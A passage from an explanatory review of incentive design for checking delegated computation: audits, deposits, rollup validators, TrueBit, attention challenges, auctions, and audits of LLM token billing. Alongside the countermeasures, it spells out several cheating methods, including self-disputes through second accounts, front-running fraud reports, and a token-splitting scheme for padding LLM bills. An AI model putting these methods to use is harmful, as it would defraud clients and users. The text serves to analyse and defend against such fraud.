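The agent must likewise earn the same from honesty as from cheating:

*r* − *c* = *r*(1 − *y*) − *Dy*, so *y* = *c*/(*r* + *D*).

In the running example, with *k*, *c* and *r* all equal to 10 and a deposit of 40, the agent cheats on 25 percent of jobs and the checker tests 20 percent of answers. The client therefore accepts a wrong answer on one job in five. With a deposit of 1,000, both rates fall to about 1 percent. A larger deposit lets the checker cover its costs by catching fewer cheats, but some cheating has to remain because otherwise the checker would earn nothing.

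The checking rate of 20 percent equals the audit rate in the contract that costs the client 18 per job. Under that contract the agent is always honest because the client has committed to auditing, even though it expects to find nothing. A checker paid out of other people's deposits saves the client the 8 per job it would have spent on audits, but the checker hasn't committed to checking, so the client gets wrong answers.

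In a rollup, a false claim may let a thief take everything users have deposited, which can be worth far more than the saved cost of computing. In *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, Mamageishvili and Felten (2023) assume that a successful thief gains *U*, a caught thief loses a deposit *R* to the checker, and a checker who misses a theft loses a stake *L*. If a check costs *C*, a claim is false with probability *C*/(*R* + *L*), and the checker tests it with probability *U*/(*R* + *U*).

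In one example, a check costs $1, the deposit is $1 million, the stake is $100,000 and a theft could take $1 billion. About one claim in 1.1 million is then false, and the checker tests 99.9 percent of claims. A theft succeeds about once in 1.1 billion claims, so the average loss is 91 cents per claim, slightly less than the cost of a check.

Adding checkers makes thefts more likely. With 12 checkers, each tests only 44 percent of claims, and the chance that nobody tests a claim is still one in 1,000, because a thief breaks even at that rate. Since the checkers share any reward, false claims have to be almost six times as frequent to make checking worthwhile. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend as few validators (the rollup's staked checkers) as possible, though a rollup may need spares in case some go offline.

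This assumes that people act exactly as the calculation predicts. At one claim an hour, a single checker would wait about 125 years on average for a false one. People seem unlikely to keep testing 99.9 percent of claims for such a rare prize unless they have another reason to.

### Planting errors on purpose

Jain and colleagues, who combined deposits with a dispute search, assumed that at least one checker would check the result. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered this unrealistic for a large public system. They designed TrueBit, a market for computation on Ethereum, so that checkers always have errors to find. On about one task in 1,000, the agent has to submit a wrong answer on purpose, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot.

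The agent must not know in advance which tasks will have a planted error. It first commits to a secret random number, then runs the program and commits to two answers, one right and one wrong. The hash of the next block on the blockchain, combined with the secret number, determines which answer the agent presents. Checkers don't know the secret number, so they have to test the answer. Once the deadline for challenges has passed, the agent reveals the number. If the error was planted, the checkers who challenged it share the jackpot, and the agent reveals its other answer so that the client still gets the right one.

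If a check costs 10, a checker has to win 10,000 per planted error to break even. The client funds this jackpot through a tax on each task. The agent knows when its own error is a planted one, and TrueBit lets it claim a share of the jackpot too. With one outside checker, the jackpot must therefore be 20,000, which requires a tax of 20 per task on top of the agent's 10.

Teutsch and Reitwießner expect the tax to be much higher, between 500 and 5,000 percent of the cost of the task. They want several checkers per task and think people may demand extra pay because the income is irregular. In the running example the tax would be between 50 and 500, so a client who could do the job alone for 40 would have no reason to pay it. But TrueBit is meant for smart contracts, where the alternative is for every Ethereum miner to repeat the computation.

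A checker might try to get more than its share of the jackpot by challenging under several names. To prevent this, Teutsch and Reitwießner halve the total payout for each additional challenge. If a lone challenger would get 40,000, two share 20,000 and three share 10,000. The agent's deposit also has to exceed the average jackpot per task, which is 40 for a lone challenger. Otherwise an agent could answer every task wrongly, challenge itself each time and wait for a planted error. The largest deposit in the running example is 40, so the client could not quite meet this condition.

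Halving the jackpot gives saboteurs a way to discourage honest checkers. Someone who finds one planted error can challenge it a hundred times, leaving honest checkers with almost nothing. If they give up, the saboteur can later submit a false answer unnoticed. Teutsch and Reitwießner advise checkers to keep picking tasks at random. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that no honest checker picks a given task is at most *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent.

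Kong and colleagues object that agents would still shirk with a small probability. In the simple game above, this happens if jackpots cover only part of the cost of checking, because the rest has to come from the deposits of agents who cheat. If a check costs 10 and earns the checker an average of 9 from jackpots, an agent with a deposit of 40 cheats with probability (10 − 9)/40, or 2.5 percent. If jackpots cover the full cost, a checker has reason to check every task even when no agent cheats. The tax therefore has to keep up with the cost of checking, which is difficult when it is paid in a volatile cryptocurrency.

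Readers of the design soon found other loopholes. Zack Lawrence pointed out that an agent could publish its secret number early to show there was no jackpot to win, so nobody would check its answer. In the revised design, an agent that does this loses its deposit, and half of it goes to whoever reports the number. Sina Habibian and Harley Swick noticed that an agent could commit to two wrong answers. If an error was due, the checkers had already won the jackpot and had little reason to test the second answer. Checkers must now say which of the two answers they challenge before they know which one the agent is presenting.

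### Making checkers prove that they checked

An attention challenge tests whether a checker has done the computation, so it can reward checking even if every answer being checked is right. Ed Felten of Offchain Labs, the company that develops the rollup Arbitrum, proposed the idea in 2019, and he and Mamageishvili later worked out the payments.

The claimant chooses a random number and publishes a challenge derived from it. Each checker combines the challenge with its own secret key and the result of the computation, then hashes the combination. If the hash falls below a threshold, the checker must post a short message. Otherwise it must stay silent. A checker that has not done the computation cannot tell which to do. The claimant commits to a result at the start but reveals it only after the checkers have had time to respond, so they cannot copy it.

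Suppose a response is due with probability *P*, earns the checker *p* and costs almost nothing to post. A checker who misses one loses a stake *L*. Checking earns *Pp* − *k* on average, while ignoring the job and staying silent earns −*PL*, so a checker does the work if

*P*(*p* + *L*) ≥ *k*.

With a stake of 40 and a response due on one job in five, a payment of 10 satisfies this condition. But the checker would then earn an average of only 2 per job for work that costs 10, so it would not sign up. To satisfy the participation constraint, *Pp* must be at least *k* plus whatever the stake could have earned elsewhere. Ignoring those forgone earnings, the payment per response must be 50, or 10 per job on average, because the stake deters shirking but does not reduce what checkers have to earn.

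Mamageishvili and Felten have the rollup itself pay this money. In the running example, the client would pay 10 to the agent and 10 to the checker, the same total as for two agents who do every job. The client could save money by giving the checker a random fifth of the jobs without telling the agent which ones. With a reward of 10 and a fine of 40, guessing still earns the agent nothing on average. The client then spends 12 per job, compared with 18 if it does the audits itself.

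*Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes a randomized test for rollups, with fines for validators who answer wrongly or too late. Such fines can keep validators attentive once they have joined, but validators need another incentive to join.

An attention challenge also cannot show how a checker learned the result. One checker could run the program and tell the others, or register under ten names and collect ten payments for one run.

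### Hidden flags and matching reports

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) proposes a blockchain whose miners train machine-learning models instead of solving useless puzzles. Its capture-the-flag protocol encourages people to check the training by rewarding them for finding hidden flags. A flag is a harmless mark that a checker can find only by repeating the part of the work that contains it.

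Flags don't spoil the answer, so they can be much more common than TrueBit's planted errors. If half of all checks turn up a flag and each check costs 10, a bounty of 20 per flag is enough to cover the cost. The client still pays an average of 10 per check, but the checker gets paid about every second job instead of once in 1,000. If the checker repeats only a random tenth of the run, each check costs 1 and the bounty can fall to 2. Cao and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, miners earn most by doing all of the training honestly. Machine-learning results are harder to check when two honest runs can give different outputs.

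Peer prediction pays checkers by comparing their reports, so the client doesn't have to know the right answer. *It Takes Two* applies this method to the verifier's dilemma. In a simple version, each job contains one of two equally common marks, visible only to someone who runs the program. Two checkers report the mark they found, and the client pays each 10 if the reports match and charges each 10 if they differ. Honest checkers always match and cover their costs. A checker who guesses matches an honest partner half the time and earns nothing on average. The client pays the two honest checkers 20 in total and the agent 10.

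The checkers need something to report that varies from job to job. If they could only report "right" or "wrong" and agents were always honest, a checker could answer "right" every time and always match. Even with the marks, both checkers could always report the first mark and collect 10 each without checking anything. The client can prevent this by also comparing their reports on different jobs, paying 20 for a match on the same job and charging 20 for a match between two different jobs. Honest checkers then receive 20 and are charged 10 on average, which leaves them 10. Checkers who always report the same mark are left with nothing.

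None of this stops two checkers from agreeing on a private code for choosing marks, such as deriving the mark from the job's number. The method works best when checkers don't know who their partners are.

### Cheats who report themselves

A reward for exposing fraud may go to the person who committed it. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, describes a cheat who has a second account registered as a validator. When an honest checker disputes the false claim, the cheat also disputes it through the second account and makes sure the second dispute finishes first. If the winner receives a share *α* of the deposit *D*, the cheat loses only (1 − *α*)*D*, and the honest checker is not paid for the work.

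If the winner receives the entire deposit of 40, the cheat loses only transaction fees. Lee reports that most rollups give challengers all or nearly all of the deposit. Arbitrum was an exception as of March 2025, guaranteeing the winner only 1 percent, although its governing community could award more.

Destroying part of the deposit makes self-disputes expensive but also gives honest checkers less reason to check. If the client destroys half of a deposit of 40, a checker gains only 20 by exposing a wrong answer. In the earlier equilibrium, the agent would then cheat on 50 percent of jobs instead of 25, even without a second account.

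A cheat without a second account can auction off the victory. It sets up a smart contract that guarantees the highest bidder's dispute will finish first and charges that bidder the second-highest bid. Challengers who lose get no reward, so they are willing to bid almost its full value. Suppose *n* bidders value the reward at slightly different amounts, spread evenly over a range of width *μ*. Lee calculates the cheat's average loss as

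(1 − *α*)*D* + 2*μ*/(*n* + 1).

The cheater loses only 10 if the deposit is 1,000, all of it goes to the winner, and nine bidders' valuations are spread over a range of 50. With more competition among the bidders, the cheater loses even less.

But it may be hard to attract nine bidders. The winner gains an average of 5, and Lee assumes that challengers will bid if this exceeds the cost of bidding. Each has only a one in nine chance of winning, though, so the average gain from bidding is about 0.56. The auction works well for the cheat only if bidding costs almost nothing. Even with two bidders, however, the cheat would lose only about 33 of its 1,000.

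### One winner or many

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* whether any division of the deposit can solve both problems. They consider *N* challengers, fewer than half of whom (*A*) secretly work with the cheat. When someone proves the fraud, the protocol pays a share *α* of the deposit to the winning challengers and destroys the rest. They require that an honest challenger not lose money on average, and that the cheat and its accomplices together lose at least a fraction *η* of the deposit.

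If only one challenger can win, the result depends on who controls the order of the disputes. If a cheat sells the first place in that order, an accomplice can always outbid everyone else, because the payment stays within the group. Honest challengers then never win, and they lose what they spent on checking. If the people who assemble the blockchain's blocks sell the first place, competition pushes its price up to nearly the whole reward. The winner then has too little left to cover the cost of checking, which it paid before the bidding started. No deposit is large enough to prevent either outcome.

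A random draw among the challengers avoids the bidding, but the reward has to cover everyone's checking costs. If each of ten challengers spends 10 on checking and the winner spends another 2 on the dispute, the reward must be at least 102.

Lee and colleagues recommend paying every challenger who submits a valid proof. Nobody then gains much by being first, so it matters little who controls the order. Let each challenger's total cost be *c*, here 12. The two goals are compatible if some *α* satisfies

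*Nc*/*D* ≤ *α* ≤ min(1, (1 − *η*)*N*/*A*).

The lower limit ensures that each honest challenger recovers its costs, and the upper limit keeps the accomplices from recovering too much of the deposit. With ten challengers, four of them accomplices, and a required loss of 70 percent, a deposit of 160 and a share of 75 percent just satisfy both limits. Each challenger receives 12, so the accomplices recover 48 and the group loses 112, the required 70 percent of the deposit.

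Lee and colleagues call this solution scale-free because the required deposit, *cA*/(1 − *η*), depends on the number of accomplices, not on the number of honest challengers. They acknowledge that this holds only while accomplices make up more than 1 − *η* of the challengers. In the example, with four accomplices, it holds for groups of 9 to 13 challengers. With 100 challengers and four accomplices, the deposit has to be 1,200 even if the protocol destroys none of it, because 100 people each need 12.

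A random draw would require slightly less money, because only one challenger would have to pay for the dispute. The main advantage of paying everyone is that a cheat can no longer shut out honest challengers by finishing first. This may become more important as rollups replace the step-by-step search with a single cryptographic proof of fraud, because a cheat knows what is wrong with its claim before anyone else does and can prepare its own proof in advance.

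The model begins after a fraud has taken place, so it leaves out the cost of checking honest claims. A challenger that receives 12 for exposing a false claim still loses 10 on each correct claim it checks. A client would have to combine this division of the deposit with jackpots, attention payments or flags.

### Copied fraud reports

Even someone with no connection to the cheat can take an honest checker's reward. Transactions usually wait in a public queue before they enter the blockchain, so someone who sees a fraud report there can copy the proof and offer a higher transaction fee to have the copy processed first. This is called front-running. *Front Running Prevention in Contracts with a Proof Submission*, a post on the same Ethereum forum, notes that a rollup could accept reports only from approved watchers, but fewer people would then be looking for fraud.

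Lee suggests two changes to how rewards are paid. The rollup could hold the reward until all disputes about a claim have ended, then take into account who reported first. This stops a cheat from winning the reward with a late dispute that finishes quickly, but someone who copies the first report can still get the copy in ahead of it. Alternatively, validators could commit to their decisions before revealing them, like the agents in Biçer and Küpçü's protocol, though each report would then take two transactions. A commitment might itself reveal that someone has found a fraud, so Lee suggests having validators submit commitments regularly as a kind of attention test.

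Copying is also a problem for naysayer proofs, which Seres, Glaeser and Bonneau introduced in *Naysayer proofs*. The agent attaches a cryptographic proof to its answer, and the blockchain accepts the answer unless someone submits a naysayer proof, a short proof that the agent's proof is false. *Incentivizing challengers in optimistic settings* points out that checkers only have to verify the agent's proof instead of repeating the computation, so people with weak computers can take part. If this lowered the cost of a check from 10 to 0.1, the agent in the earlier game would cheat on 0.25 percent of jobs instead of 25 percent. But the agent would have to produce the proof, which can cost many times as much as the job.

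In *Rewardable Naysayer Proofs*, Avitabile, Siniscalchi and Visconti (2025) argue that people who submit these proofs need a reward and that generic defenses against front-running fail. Their solution uses proofs of sequential work, which show that someone has carried out a long series of steps that cannot run in parallel. A copier who starts only after seeing the report can't catch up by using more computers. The method requires no additional infrastructure, but it also delays honest checkers.

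### Who pays checkers in 2026?

The largest rollups still leave most checking unpaid. Base and Arbitrum let anyone become a validator, but validators typically earn nothing as long as every claim is right, according to *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). A validator on Arbitrum also needs a stake of at least 3,600 ether to post or dispute a claim. Anchuri and colleagues value the stake at about $9.8 million. At 5 percent interest, that money could earn $56 an hour elsewhere, while running the computer costs about $1 an hour.

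People with a lot of money in a rollup have their own reasons to check it. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected this for high-stakes tasks, regardless of the jackpot. But each person would still prefer to let someone else do the checking.

Anchuri and colleagues studied how a rollup could pay for checking. It would reward validators for locking up their stakes and a larger group of "attention nodes" for proving that they had processed the transactions. However, one operator can register many identities and use a single run for all of them. In Proof of Diligence, a scheme from 2024, an additional identity requires almost no additional computing. TRACE, a newer scheme, requires each identity to produce its own cryptographic proof that it knows a trace of the run. Anchuri and colleagues estimate that these proofs would cost $0.91 an hour per identity on Arbitrum.

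Suppose a rollup divides a fixed sum *S* equally among all identities. Running a computer costs each operator *m*, and each identity costs another *d*. If *n* operators with one identity each are to cover their costs, *S*/*n* must be at least *m* + *d*. To make a second identity unprofitable,

2*S*/(*n* + 1) − 2*d* ≤ *S*/*n* − *d*.

Together these conditions give

*n* ≤ 1 + 2*d*/*m*.

With *m* = $1 and *d* = $0.91, the rollup can support only two independent operators this way. A larger sum would lead them to register more identities instead. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the limit applies to any reward whose total does not fall as identities join. Making the trace 16 times as long raises the limit to 29 operators, but each identity then costs about $14 an hour. The rollup would have to pay at least $15 an hour for each $1 computer, and most of that money would go to proofs whose main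 purpose is to make extra identities expensive.

A reward that shrinks as more identities join works at the lower cost. In the paper's example, each of *x* identities receives 63 − 2*x* dollars an hour. With 30 operators running one identity each, every operator receives $3 an hour and makes a profit of $1.09. If one of them adds a second identity, the payment falls to $1 per identity and that operator loses $0.82. With one identity per operator, the attention nodes cost the rollup $90 an hour and five validators cost another $308, for a total of about $3.5 million a year.

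The same payments also support an equilibrium in which 15 operators have two identities each, so the rollup would pay for 30 checkers but get only 15. Each operator makes $3.18 an hour and would make only $3.09 if it gave up an identity.

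## When the client does not know what honest work costs

The running example has so far assumed an honest cost of 10, but a real client may not know this figure. It may not know how long the program will run, what a unit of computing costs each agent, or how much computing an agent did before sending its bill. A second agent can confirm the running time from the program's trace, but the trace doesn't show what an agent pays for electricity, so the client has to discover that price through competition. An agent can also pad its bill while delivering a good answer, so checking answers may not expose the fraud.

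### Paying for a running time that two agents report

No general method can predict how long a program will run. The Minimal Refereed Mechanism therefore pays two agents according to the running time *t* that both report. Each receives *M*(*t*), the cost of running and hashing *t* steps, plus a small profit.

In the earlier example, the limit is 1,000,000 steps and the profit is 2,000. If the program stops after 400,000 steps, the client pays each agent 402,000, compared with 1,002,000 under a flat payment based on the limit. With a single agent and no audits, paying by reported time would save the client nothing, because the agent would always report the limit.

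Two agents could run the program properly and still agree to report a million steps. Each would then make a profit of 602,000 instead of 2,000. But if one of them reported the true time instead, it would earn more. The client would check for the halting state at that step, and the truthful agent would win the prize of 2,004,200 and keep 1,604,100 after its costs.

The mechanism still requires the client to know *M*. Kong and colleagues measure effort in steps of the program and use the same function for both agents, so a million steps must cost Alice as much as they cost Bob. Suppose the client believes a million steps cost 10 and pays each agent 10.02. If Bob's real cost is 14, he loses almost 4 by being honest. He would rather refuse the job or submit an invented result, which costs him nothing. If Alice expects him to invent a result, she no longer has a reason to run the whole program,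 since she can beat a lazy partner with much less work.

Setting *M* too high is safer. If the client assumes a cost of 14 for both agents, it pays about 28 per job instead of 20, and Alice makes a profit of about 4. She still has no reason to lie. If both agents submitted the same wrong result, she would earn about 14, while a truthful result would win her a prize of about 28 and leave her with 18. The client therefore needs a figure that covers the agent with the higher cost, and it overpays the other one.

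Asking the agents to report their costs as well would not help. The client can settle a disagreement between Alice and Bob about the running time by looking for the halting state, but nothing in the trace would settle a disagreement about the price of electricity. Even if they agree on the price, they may both have picked the same high number.

### Auctions that attract cheats

Clients usually learn what suppliers will accept by letting them compete. In a second-price procurement auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, the lowest bidder gets the job, and the client pays it the second-lowest bid. If honest work costs one agent 10 and another 14, and both bid truthfully, the first gets the job and receives 14.

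Neither agent gains by bidding anything other than its own cost, as long as both intend to do the work. An agent's bid affects whether it wins the job, but not how much it is paid if it wins. If the cheaper agent, whose cost is 10, bid 12, it would still receive 14. If it bid 15, it would lose the job and its profit of 4. The other agent could win by bidding 9, but it would receive 10 for work that costs it 14.

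This reasoning fails if a bidder can cheat. An agent that plans to guess has almost no costs, so it can underbid every honest agent and still profit. If the client never audits, a cheat that bids 1 against the two honest agents wins the job and receives 10 for a guess. With two such cheats, the price falls to about 1, which looks excellent to the client, but the answer is worthless.

A low audit rate does not solve the problem. Suppose the client audits one answer in ten and can collect a fine of 40. At a price of *r*, a guess earns 0.9*r* − 4 on average, which is positive for any price above about 4.4. A cheat can therefore bid 4.4, win against an honest bid of 10, and make an average profit of 5 at a price of 10. The agent with an honest cost of 10 would also do better to bid 4.4 and guess, so whoever wins the auction guesses instead of doing the work.

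The client has to make guessing unprofitable at whatever price *r* the auction produces. Belenkiy and colleagues give a bound that doesn't depend on the agents' costs: a client with a fine cap of *F* must audit at least a share *r*/(*r* + *F*) of answers. In the example, the client pays 14 and audits 14/54, or about 26 percent, of answers. The client announces the formula in advance and calculates the rate once it knows the price. Honest agents still do best to bid their true costs, because the price and the audit rate both depend only on the other agents' bids. Auditing slightly more than the minimum gives cheats a reason to stay away.

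The client now spends 14 on the agent and about 10.4 on audits, for a total of 24.4. A client that knew the cheaper agent's cost would spend 18, so not knowing it adds 6.4 to the price of a job. More competition would lower both the payment to the agent and the spending on audits. If the second agent's cost were 11, the client would pay 11, audit 22 percent of answers and spend about 19.6 in total.

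The client ignores the winner's bid when setting the audit rate because a cheat could otherwise lower the rate by bidding less. Against an honest bid of 10, a cheat that bid 1 would face audits on only 2 percent of answers and earn 9 on average. Ignoring the bid does forgo some savings, since the client could learn the winner's cost from a truthful bid. If the client knew that the winner's honest cost was 10, it would have to audit only 10/54, or 18.5 percent, of answers, and would save about 3 per job.

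The client also needs a maximum price, because a higher price means more audits. If fines are capped at 40, a price of *r* costs the client *r* + 40*r*/(*r* + 40) in total. This total reaches 40, the cost of doing the job alone, at a price of about 24.7, so the client should reject any higher price. The limit also protects the client if the two bidders agree that the loser will bid very high.

Some clients cannot audit often enough to hold this kind of auction. At an audit rate of 10 percent and a fine of 40, guessing is unprofitable only at prices up to 4.4, and neither agent would do the work for that. To pay 14 at this audit rate, the client would need a deposit of 126 from every bidder.

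Saboteurs are a bigger problem in an auction than when the client assigns jobs at random, because a saboteur can win every job by bidding 0. At the minimum audit rate of 20 percent, it breaks even. If the honest bid is 10, doubling the audit rate would make the saboteur lose money but raise the client's cost per job from 18 to 26. Limiting the share of jobs that one bidder can win would be cheaper, if the client can tell who the bidders are.

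### Mechanisms with verification

*Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) studies a client that wants a set of tasks done as soon as possible but doesn't know how fast each agent can work. In its mechanisms with verification, the client pays after the work is done and it has seen how long each agent took. An agent can lie about its speed beforehand but can't finish faster than its machine allows.

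Their solution pays each agent compensation for the time it took, plus a bonus that is larger the sooner the whole project finishes. In one version, the bonus equals how much time the agent's participation takes off the project. Suppose there are two tasks and each unit of time costs an agent 1. Alice needs 10 units per task and Bob needs 14. The client gives them one task each, and the project finishes after 14 units. Without Alice, Bob would need 28 units for both tasks, so she receives 10 in compensation and a bonus of 14. Without Bob, Alice would need 20, so he receives 14 in compensation and a bonus of 6.

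The compensation cancels out each agent's cost, so the agent's profit is its bonus. The bonus is larger when the project finishes earlier, so the agent wants it to finish early, as the client does. If Alice claimed to need only 4 units per task, the client would give her both tasks. She would take 20 units to finish them, and her bonus would fall to 8. If she claimed to need 30 units per task, the client would give both tasks to Bob and she would earn nothing.

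A client who delegates a computation can see when the answer arrives but not what the agent did in the meantime. Alice finishes after 10 units but could hold back her result until Bob finishes at 14. This would not delay the project, so her bonus would stay the same and her compensation would rise by 4. Nisan and Ronen rule this out by treating the time an agent takes as its cost, but a machine that sits idle or works for another client costs its owner less than the time it bills. An agent could also appear very fast by immediately returning a guess, so the client still has to test the answers.

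### Announcing prizes or asking for bids

A client can also announce a prize and let agents decide whether it is worth the work. In *V3rified*, Terzoglou, Gong and colleagues compare such prizes with auctions. Their client has a fixed budget and a deadline, and each agent privately knows what the job would cost it and how long it would take. The client wants several agents to answer, so that it does not depend on any one of them, and it wants the first answer to arrive quickly.

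Auctions are called revelation mechanisms because agents first report their costs and times. An announced prize is a non-revelation mechanism, in which the client sees only which answers arrive and when. Terzoglou and colleagues use *k*\* as a benchmark, defined as the largest number of agents whose costs the budget could cover if the client knew every agent's cost.

Splitting the budget equally among everyone who answers attracts at least half of *k*\* agents. No announced prize can guarantee a larger share in every case. Suppose the budget is 30 and two agents can both finish only at the deadline. If each has a cost of 15, the client must pay each of them 15 to attract both. If their costs are 10 and 20 instead, the budget still covers both, but the client sees the same two answers at the same time and pays 15 each, so the agent with a cost of 20 stays out.

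A less equal split works better when the budget can support many agents. Under the harmonic rule, the fastest agent gets 1/*m* of the budget, the next gets 1/(*m* + 1), and so on, with *m* as small as the budget permits. If three agents answer, they get 33, 25 and 20 percent. This rule attracts at least 1 − 1/*e* − 8/*k*\* of the benchmark, which approaches 63 percent as *k*\* grows. The guarantee exceeds one half only when the budget could cover at least 61 agents. In simulations with randomly drawn costs, both rules did better than their guarantees.

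Announced prizes cannot guarantee both speed and more than one answer. The fastest agent may need nearly the whole budget to cover its costs, and the client doesn't know whether it does. Any rule that reserves a fixed share for a second agent may therefore offer the fastest one too little. Terzoglou and colleagues show that this conflict disappears if the client can infer an agent's cost from its speed, because the client can then set the right prize for each arrival time.

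An auction can achieve both aims without that assumption, but it needs faster agents to have higher costs. In this auction, most of the winners are the cheapest bidders, and each receives the next-lowest bid. The client spends the rest of its budget on one fast, expensive agent. Suppose the budget is 60, the agents' costs are 10, 14, 20, 40 and 50, and the auction is set for a target of three. The agent with a cost of 10 receives 14, which leaves 46. The fastest agent the client can then afford has a cost of 40, and it receives all 46. The client gets two answers instead of the three its budget could cover, but one comes from a much faster agent.

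If one agent claims to be both slower and more expensive than another, this auction awards the job to nobody. This rule discourages certain lies, but it would also let a saboteur cancel a job by submitting one such bid, unless the client removes those bids first.

The results assume that the client can check every answer cheaply and pays nothing for a wrong one, so an agent that bids low and guesses earns nothing. These assumptions suit tasks such as producing cryptographic proofs, which the paper's market is for. In the running example, a check costs 40, so the client would have to combine the auction with random audits. If the price were 46 and fines were capped at 40, the client would have to audit 53 percent of the fast agent's answers.

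### Bills for more work than the agent did

Suppose an agent runs the program for 10, sends the right answer and claims the work cost 14. If an audit exposes the false bill, the client pays only 10 and collects a fine of 40. At an audit rate of *λ*, overbilling by *x* earns the agent (1 − *λ*)*x* − 40*λ* on average, so the client can deter it by auditing at least *x*/(*x* + 40) of bills, or about 9 percent for an overcharge of 4.

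A client that already audits 26 percent of answers to deter guessing needs no extra audits to deter overbilling, if re-running the program also shows how much work it takes. Guessing is the extreme case of overbilling, in which the agent bills for 14 and does no work. The client needs a separate remedy for overbilling when it audits less because it can check answers cheaply, or when auditing an answer does not show how much work went into it.

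A client with many agents can audit more when unusually many of them send high bills. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives efficient algorithms for audit policies that respond to the distribution of agents' reports and for policies that don't, including when the number of audits is limited. Its examples are social services and credit, where applicants may misreport their circumstances, but an agent that bills a client has a similar incentive to inflate the bill.

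### Language models that charge by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces in one step. The same text can consist of different tokens. A model might write "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could claim that it wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) models the provider's profit as its revenue minus the costs of generating the text and preparing a false report. The generation cost depends on the tokens the model actually produced, so every token the provider adds to the bill is extra profit, minus the cost of preparing the false report. That cost is practically zero if the provider misreports by splitting tokens at random.

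Competition makes the problem worse, as it does in an auction. A dishonest provider can advertise a price per token 20 percent below an honest rival's and report 25 percent more tokens. It then earns as much per answer as the rival, but its lower advertised price attracts more customers.

If providers had to publish the probability of each token, users could catch crude lies. Many providers use top-*p* sampling, in which the model chooses only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. If a provider reports a token outside this set, the user can prove that the report is false. Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest report that passes this test is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

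But the provider doesn't need the longest report. Velasco and colleagues designed a simple method that repeatedly splits the token with the highest index in the model's vocabulary, since such tokens tend to be long. After a set number of splits, the provider runs the model once over the new sequence to check whether it passes the test. The provider reports the new sequence if it passes and the true one otherwise.

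They tested this on answers to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. With the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent at *p* = 0.99, 1.8 percent at *p* = 0.95 and 0.28 percent at *p* = 0.90. The extra revenue could exceed the cost of the additional run. These figures are for a temperature of 1.3, a setting that makes the model's choices more varied, and the method succeeded only at temperatures above 1. Users who want predictable answers are therefore less likely to be overcharged this way, at least if the provider publishes the true probabilities.

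### Charging by the character

Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, because the user can count characters without trusting the provider. They also prove that any pricing rule that sums token prices must take nearly this form to keep the provider honest. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. Since single characters are themselves tokens, any text can be split into characters, and its price must be the sum of their prices.

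The rule allows different prices for different characters. If all characters have the same price, a provider can keep its average profit margin by setting that price to its price per token times the average number of tokens per character in past answers. For example, a provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages one token for every four characters would charge $2.50 per million characters.

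The margin then varies from one answer to the next. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a provider that used to make a 20 percent margin on every answer would still profit on 92.4 percent of them. It would lose money on answers with few characters per token, including many in languages other than English. The provider might respond by charging more per character for those languages or by serving their speakers less well. But it would now profit from a tokenizer that fits more text into each token, since that lowers its costs without lowering the price.

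Charging by the character removes a provider's reason to lie about tokens, but the provider can still earn more by making its model wordier. It can also run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Charging by the character cannot work for the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, because users can't count characters they never see.

### Detecting padded bills

If providers keep charging by the token, an auditor can test whether their bills are too high on average. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) assumes a trusted auditor who knows the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and estimates, for each answer, the average number of tokens the model would use to write that text.

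The auditor makes this estimate by having the model write the text again several times, blocking any token that does not match the text. Blocking distorts how often the model chooses each way of splitting the text into tokens, so the auditor weights the samples to correct this. The auditor also draws the number of samples at random, which makes it possible to remove the remaining bias.

The test works like a series of bets against the provider. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + *wE* after each answer. Here *E* is the number of tokens by which the bill exceeds the estimate (negative if the bill is lower), and *w* is a small number chosen in advance. An honest provider's bills are sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it, so the stake does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, provided that *w* is small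 enough to keep the stake from becoming negative. The auditor accuses the provider once the stake exceeds 20.

If a provider adds one token per answer, the stake grows by about 7 percent per answer when *w* is 0.07, the value used for the Llama model. Ignoring random variation, the stake passes 20 after about 45 answers, or about 16 if the provider adds three tokens per answer. In experiments on three models, the auditor caught the overcharging providers within about 70 answers. It accused no honest providers in 150 audits per model, each covering up to 100 answers.

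A 5 percent chance of a false accusation may still be too high if the accusation leads to a large fine. The auditor can lower it with fairly few extra answers, because the stake grows exponentially. With a threshold of 1,000, an honest provider has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being accused, and the auditor needs about 100 answers instead of 45 to catch a provider that adds one token to each.

A fine would not have to be large, although Velasco and colleagues do not calculate one. Suppose a provider answers a million prompts an hour, adds one token to each answer and charges $10 per million tokens. Even if the auditor tests only one answer an hour and needs 70 of them to detect the overcharging, the provider gains $700 before it is caught. The auditor can also use old bills that customers have saved, so a provider cannot escape by becoming honest when the audit begins.

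The main obstacle to an audit is access to the model. Anyone can audit a provider that serves a model with public weights, but the owner of a closed model would have to give the auditor the model's token probabilities. Velasco and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances, but they note in their pricing paper that the law mainly concerns safety and fundamental rights, not the accuracy of bills. A provider could also give the auditor false probabilities that match its false bills, so the auditor needs some way to confirm that the probabilities come from the model customers use.

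## Programs whose correct output is not unique

Replication, trace hashes and dispute searches depend on two honest runs giving exactly the same result. Most machine-learning jobs don't meet this condition. Computers round after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum.

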